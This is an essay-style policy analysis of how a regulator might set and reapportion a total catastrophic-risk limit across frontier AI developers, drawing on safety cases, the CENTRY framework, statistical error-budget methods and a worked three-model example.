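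If a fixed total of risk were reapportioned among developers, one developer's higher risk would leave less for the others, who would have to strengthen their safeguards or restrict their models. Company policies can instead allow weaker safeguards when competitors' safeguards are weak. Anthropic commits to strong safeguards in certain cases where its competitors have them too, or where it has a clear lead. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change and finds that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

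Each company's reasoning is understandable, because a careful developer that stops while others continue may lose its influence and reduce total risk very little. But a limit on total risk can be binding only if someone has authority over all the developers who contribute to it, and none of these policies or laws makes anyone responsible for even adding up the developers' estimates.

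## What periodic reapportionment would require

Suppose a government made one regulator responsible for keeping the combined risk from all frontier models within a single limit, a job nobody has now. Every quarter, the regulator would work through six steps, most of which require data or authority that is at least partly missing.

| Step | Data needed | Do the data exist? | Authority needed | Does it exist? |
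|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List current versions and configurations | Weights, scaffolds, safeguards, access, tasks run | For developers' own products, but poorly for other companies' | To demand the list | Partly, in the EU and California |
| 2. Estimate each source's risk, with its uncertainty | Capability tests, attack attempts, safeguard failures | Partly, with very wide ranges | To set a common method | No regulator has set one |
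| 3. Add the estimates | Figures for the same harm and period | No | To collect them from every developer | Not in any one body |
| 4. Compare the sum with the total | An agreed total | No | To set the total | Legislatures could, but have not |
| 5. Reassign the shares | What each use is worth and what a restriction would cost | Mostly inside companies | To cut one developer's share because another's risk rose | No |
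| 6. Restrict or withdraw what no longer fits | How much each restriction lowers the risk | Partly | To reach every copy in use | Not for downloaded weights |

### From a list of models to a total

The list in the first step has to include likely misuse as well as software. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for doing so are immature. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a standard report on where a model runs, what it can do and how secure it is. The proposal is based on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It covers only systems that developers use internally, and it would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests two US agencies for the job, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,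 but neither has the power to require reports of AI incidents.

In the second step, a regulator could require a larger safety margin for poorly tested models. Mehta would measure how well a model has been tested by counting the hours that experts spend attacking it, weighted by the experts' independence and access. Under the proposal's illustrative figures, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if the testers can examine the model's weights, but as 200 if they can only send it queries.

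Adding the estimates is mathematically simple, because expected harms add up even when the sources share a cause. The uncertainties are harder to combine. Suppose ten models each have an estimated risk of 1 unit with a standard error of 1. The total is 10, with a standard error of about 3 if the errors are independent, but 10 if they all come from the same mistake. Shared mistakes are plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one company's agents may also work on similar agents elsewhere.

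The fourth step needs a total risk limit, and there is little agreement on what it should be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a limit for one system, a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Thirty systems just under that limit would have a combined probability close to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for every risk, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. Spread over five years, that is about 1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the limit in the example. The estimates and the limit may not describe the same harm, and the experts were judging AI as a whole. But if the estimates are even roughly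 right, a regulator with a strict total would have no spare risk to reassign in the first quarter and would have to begin with cuts.

### Dividing the total and enforcing the shares

To divide the total, the regulator needs a rule. Mehta's "effective compute-at-risk" could provide one:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. Mehta would score a model again whenever its reach changed, and would set a minimum R for very capable models so that a model in a sealed test environment did not count as harmless. A and R are measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry, so if every model became twice as autonomous, every A would stay the same. The score might therefore help to divide a total, but it could not show whether the industry had exceeded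 that total.

Restrictions can also move risk instead of removing it. If the regulator withdraws a model that contributes 20 units of risk and half its users switch to an equally risky one, total risk falls by only 10 units. Milder measures may work better. Mehta lists several, including limits on tools, isolation from networks and caps on the speed of deployment.

### Safety cases that change with the system

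Two proposals would keep the estimates current between reviews. The first builds on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965.

Traditionally, engineers write a safety case to get a system approved and then seldom change it. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) point out in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that, on this view, an argument that needs updating once the system is in use was invalid from the start. Frontier models change so often that few arguments about them would count as valid by that standard. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* had already proposed that aviation engineers instead maintain the case throughout the system's life.

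In December 2024, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* proposed a Dynamic Safety Case Management System, which links safety claims to indicators that the developer monitors. Suppose a safety case claims that a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, but the developer measures a rate of 97 percent after release. Three times as many dangerous requests are getting through as claimed, so the developer knows which part of the argument has failed and roughly how much the risk estimate must rise.

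A safety case can also state when it expires. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the case allows for one year's expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must prepare a new case. Because the allowance limits improvement rather than time, a very good scaffold could use it up within weeks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. In their view, safety cases for frontier AI mostly consist of arguments, made at release, that tests have found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision, and note that frontier AI has no settled standards from which to derive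 detailed requirements. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Indicators also miss whatever nobody thought to measure. When Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, logging was off too, so an indicator that relied on those logs would have shown nothing unusual. Even a perfect indicator would cover only the argument for one system, so someone would still have to add up the risks across systems.

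### CENTRY's continual estimates

CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's framework for splitting one AI system's risk budget among data, hardware and models, goes further by estimating risk after every interaction. It does not divide risk among developers, or even among one developer's products.

In each cycle, CENTRY predicts the system's next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, infers which component may be responsible and updates its own model. If a component's risk rating is above its limit, CENTRY restricts or reconfigures that component. The budgets stay fixed, so CENTRY enforces shares but does not reapportion them.

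Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines:

1. CENTRY predicts a 96 percent chance of a cautious answer and a 4 percent chance of a confident one without sources.
2. The assistant replies confidently that two drugs need no special monitoring. The surprise is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the alert level of 2.5.
3. CENTRY rates the risk from data at 0.977, from hardware at 0.011 and from the model at 0.036. The limits are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.
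4. It disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The predicted data rating falls to 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers for illustration. Their rating of 0.977 is the inferred probability that a hidden measure of data risk is above zero, not the probability that a patient comes to harm. To compare such ratings with a total risk target, someone would have to calibrate them against actual harm.

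The framework rests on eight assumptions. CENTRY can observe everything the system receives and does, but not its internal workings. The component risks are hidden, and they change more slowly than the interactions. Each component has a budget. CENTRY can restrict the components through an outside interface. These restrictions influence the system's later behavior without dictating it, and the system keeps running throughout.

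These conditions could hold for a service that a developer runs on its own computers. They fail for downloaded weights because CENTRY could not observe or restrict most copies. Replacing a model version is also a problem because its risk may jump overnight, and CENTRY would have to infer the change from behavior alone.

The mathematical guarantees require very accurate estimates. Suppose an operator wants a 99 percent chance that all three components stay within budget every day for a 90-day quarter. Dividing the remaining 1 percent equally among three components and 90 days leaves about 0.0037 percent for each component each day. The error in CENTRY's estimated probabilities must not exceed that figure. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the framework experimentally, so it is unclear whether any real system could meet this condition.

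### A year with three models

In this invented example of reapportionment, three developers have one model each, and the total risk target is 100 units each quarter. The regulator assigns 80 units and holds 20 in reserve. Each cell gives a cautious estimate of a model's risk, followed by the model's share after that quarter's review.

| Quarter | Event | Model A | Model B | Model C | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
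| 1 | First apportionment | 24 / 30 | 20 / 25 | 16 / 25 | 20 |
| 2 | A gains a scaffold | 42 / 42 | 20 / 25 | 16 / 25 | 8 |
| 3 | A new version replaces B | 42 / 42 | 30 / 30 | 22 / 25 | 3 |
| 4 | Outsiders improve C | 33 / 33 | 30 / 30 | 37 / 37 | 0 |

In the second quarter, a scaffold lets model A work overnight without supervision. Its estimated risk rises to 42 units, 12 more than its share, and the regulator covers the difference from the reserve. In the third quarter, B's developer switches off the old version, which frees 25 units. The new version needs 30, so the reserve shrinks by another 5.

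Model C has public weights. By the fourth quarter, other companies have fine-tuned it and built better scaffolds, and its risk has reached 37 units. The regulator cannot reclaim any of C's share, because nobody can recall the copies. C needs 12 more units and the reserve has only 3, so the other 9 have to come from A or B. The regulator makes A's developer limit overnight work, which brings A down from 42 units to 33, so the developer loses more than a fifth of its share because of a model it had nothing to do with.

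The next year starts with 37 units already taken. To rebuild a reserve of 20, the regulator would have to cut A and B's combined use from 63 units to 43.

Fixed shares would have worked well in this example. If the regulator had kept A to 30 units and B to 25 all year, the fourth-quarter total would have been 92, because the untouched reserve would have absorbed C's growth to 37. Without any reassessment, the total would have reached 109. Most of the safety here therefore comes from remeasuring the risks and enforcing a limit. Reapportionment mainly gave A's customers two quarters of overnight work, and it used up the reserve.

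The result also depends on the period the limit covers. The estimates for the first three quarters add up to 232 units. If the regulator limited only the yearly average to 100, the fourth quarter could reach 168, and the next year would begin far above the limit.

### An unknown number of releases

The reserve ran out because the regulator did not know how many changes to expect. Statisticians have a similar problem when they test a growing list of hypotheses. Each test can produce a false positive, and they may want to keep the probability of at least one false positive below, say, 5 percent, however many tests they run.

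One solution is alpha spending. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits it to Foster and Stine and describes it as dividing a global error budget among all the hypotheses.

 

The proof that *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* cites is short: if the allowances add up to 5 percent, the probability of any false positive cannot exceed 5 percent, even when the tests influence one another. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, use a sequence of allowances in their experiments that never runs out. Test number k gets the fraction

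6 ÷ (π²k²)

These fractions add up to 1, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. A regulator could divide a lifetime total among AI releases in the same way, although the statisticians do not propose this. The table compares the result with a flatter sequence, proportional to k^−1.6, and with equal shares for 24 releases. At OpenAI's recent pace, 24 releases would take about four years.

| Release | 6 ÷ (π²k²) | Proportional to k^−1.6 | Equal shares for 24 |
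|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 44% | 4.2% |
| 2nd | 15% | 14% | 4.2% |
| 5th | 2.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 10th | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 25th | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0 |

Equal shares require a known maximum number of releases, and the 25th release gets nothing. The other two sequences never reach zero, but they give the first release many times as much as the tenth, which will probably be more capable and may need a larger share. Developers would also have a strong reason to release early.

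These sequences are so harsh because they limit a lifetime total. If the limit instead applies to the risk in each quarter, a developer that shuts down a model frees that model's share for the next one. Publicly released weights are closer to the statistical case because their share can't be reused.

Medical researchers have found that cutting a treatment's error allowance partway through a trial can push the overall error rate above its limit. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) studies trials in which treatments can join or leave at any time and researchers test each one repeatedly. Under an earlier method, a treatment's allowance could shrink after an interim test had already used the larger one. The paper's new method counts every unfinished treatment as still occupying its place. By analogy, a regulator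 with a yearly or lifetime limit on total risk could not cut a model's share in June as if the model had caused no risk since January.

More efficient methods save allowances from some tests for later ones, but their guarantees generally hold only if the tests are independent. Yao and colleagues note that treatments in one trial may not be independent, because researchers often compare them with the same control group. AI models that share training methods and weaknesses would raise the same problem.

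### Objections to moving the shares

Risk estimates may be too noisy to justify changing developers' shares. Suppose each quarter's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three, with an independent error each time. If a model's true risk doubles from one quarter to the next, the new estimate will still be lower than the old one about a third of the time, so a regulator that followed the estimates would often cut the wrong developer's share.

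Using the same method every quarter would help, because much of the error would repeat and cancel out when quarters are compared. If the part of the error that varied between quarters were only a factor of 1.3, a true doubling would look like a decline about 3 percent of the time. The regulator could also ignore small changes. But an error that repeats every quarter still distorts the comparison with the total. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* agreed with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is far too imprecise to tell whether a sum of 92 is really below 100. Noise is therefore a stronger objection to the fourth step than to the fifth.

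Assessments may also take longer than the interval between releases. If five developers each release a model every two months, the regulator receives 30 a year. If each assessment takes four months, as METR's latest review of Anthropic nearly did, ten are under way at any time. Making every release wait for its assessment would delay it by twice the interval between releases. A less disruptive rule would give a new version its predecessor's share and make the developer restrict it until quick tests suggest that it fits within that share. Mehta similarly bases the basic requirements on averages over a few weeks to a few quarters, but lets a single alarming test result tighten them immediately.

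Each regular review gives companies and governments a chance to loosen the limits. Anthropic revised two of its danger thresholds between its first two risk reports, and finance has had similar reversals. According to Mehta, US regulators tightened the rules for designating systemically important financial institutions in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly undo this. Mehta's own scheme would relax safety requirements when AI progress slows, which would invite arguments about whether progress had slowed.

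The best protection is probably to let a quarterly review move shares but require a separate public procedure to raise the total. Whenever a threshold changed, developers could also report their results against the old one, so readers could see whether a model had passed only because of the change. Neither rule would stop a determined government, but both would make loosening easier to notice.

Finally, companies need to be able to plan. A developer may spend months building a product and then lose part of its share because of someone else's model, as A's developer did. The regulator could promise that no share would fall by more than 10 percent in a quarter. In the example, A and B could then have given up at most 7.2 units between them, and the reserve would have needed 4.8 units instead of 3 to cover C. The promise would make shares more predictable, but the larger reserve would leave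 companies less to use at the start.

### Wide margins and pre-approved changes

A regulator could avoid much of this work by fixing the shares and leaving wide margins. The margin needed depends on how old an estimate can get before a new one replaces it, which is the interval between reviews plus the time an assessment takes. The table assumes that each assessment takes four months and that risk doubles every six months.

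| Reviews | Greatest age of an estimate | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 5 months | 1.8 times |
| Quarterly | 7 months | 2.2 times |
| Yearly | 16 months | 6.3 times |
| Every four years | 52 months | About 400 times |

With reviews every four years, a developer could launch a model only if its estimated risk was no more than about 1/400 of its share. That may be acceptable for a narrow product with little potential for harm, but it would exclude many useful systems. Yearly reviews with a sixfold margin look much more practical if risk doesn't grow faster than expected.

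Speeding up assessments can help more than doing them more often. If an assessment took one month instead of four, quarterly reviews would need a margin of only 1.6, less than monthly reviews need with four-month assessments. The regulator would also do a third as many assessments.

Another option is to approve limits on change in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI. For the coding assistant, a plan might allow twice as many tasks and a specified set of new tools, as long as the safeguards keep passing agreed tests. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that safety cases list the changes they cover and those that require an update.

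Pre-approval still uses up part of the total. If the plan lets the number of tasks double and the new tools could raise the risk per task by half, the assistant needs from the start a share three times its current risk. A plan also cannot cover new models or changes that other companies make to public weights. For those, the regulator would need to do full reassessments and keep a reserve.

Still, pre-approved limits are the easiest of these methods to start using. A regulator can set them for a single product, whereas fixed shares and reapportionment both require governments to agree first on how much total catastrophic risk to accept from all developers.
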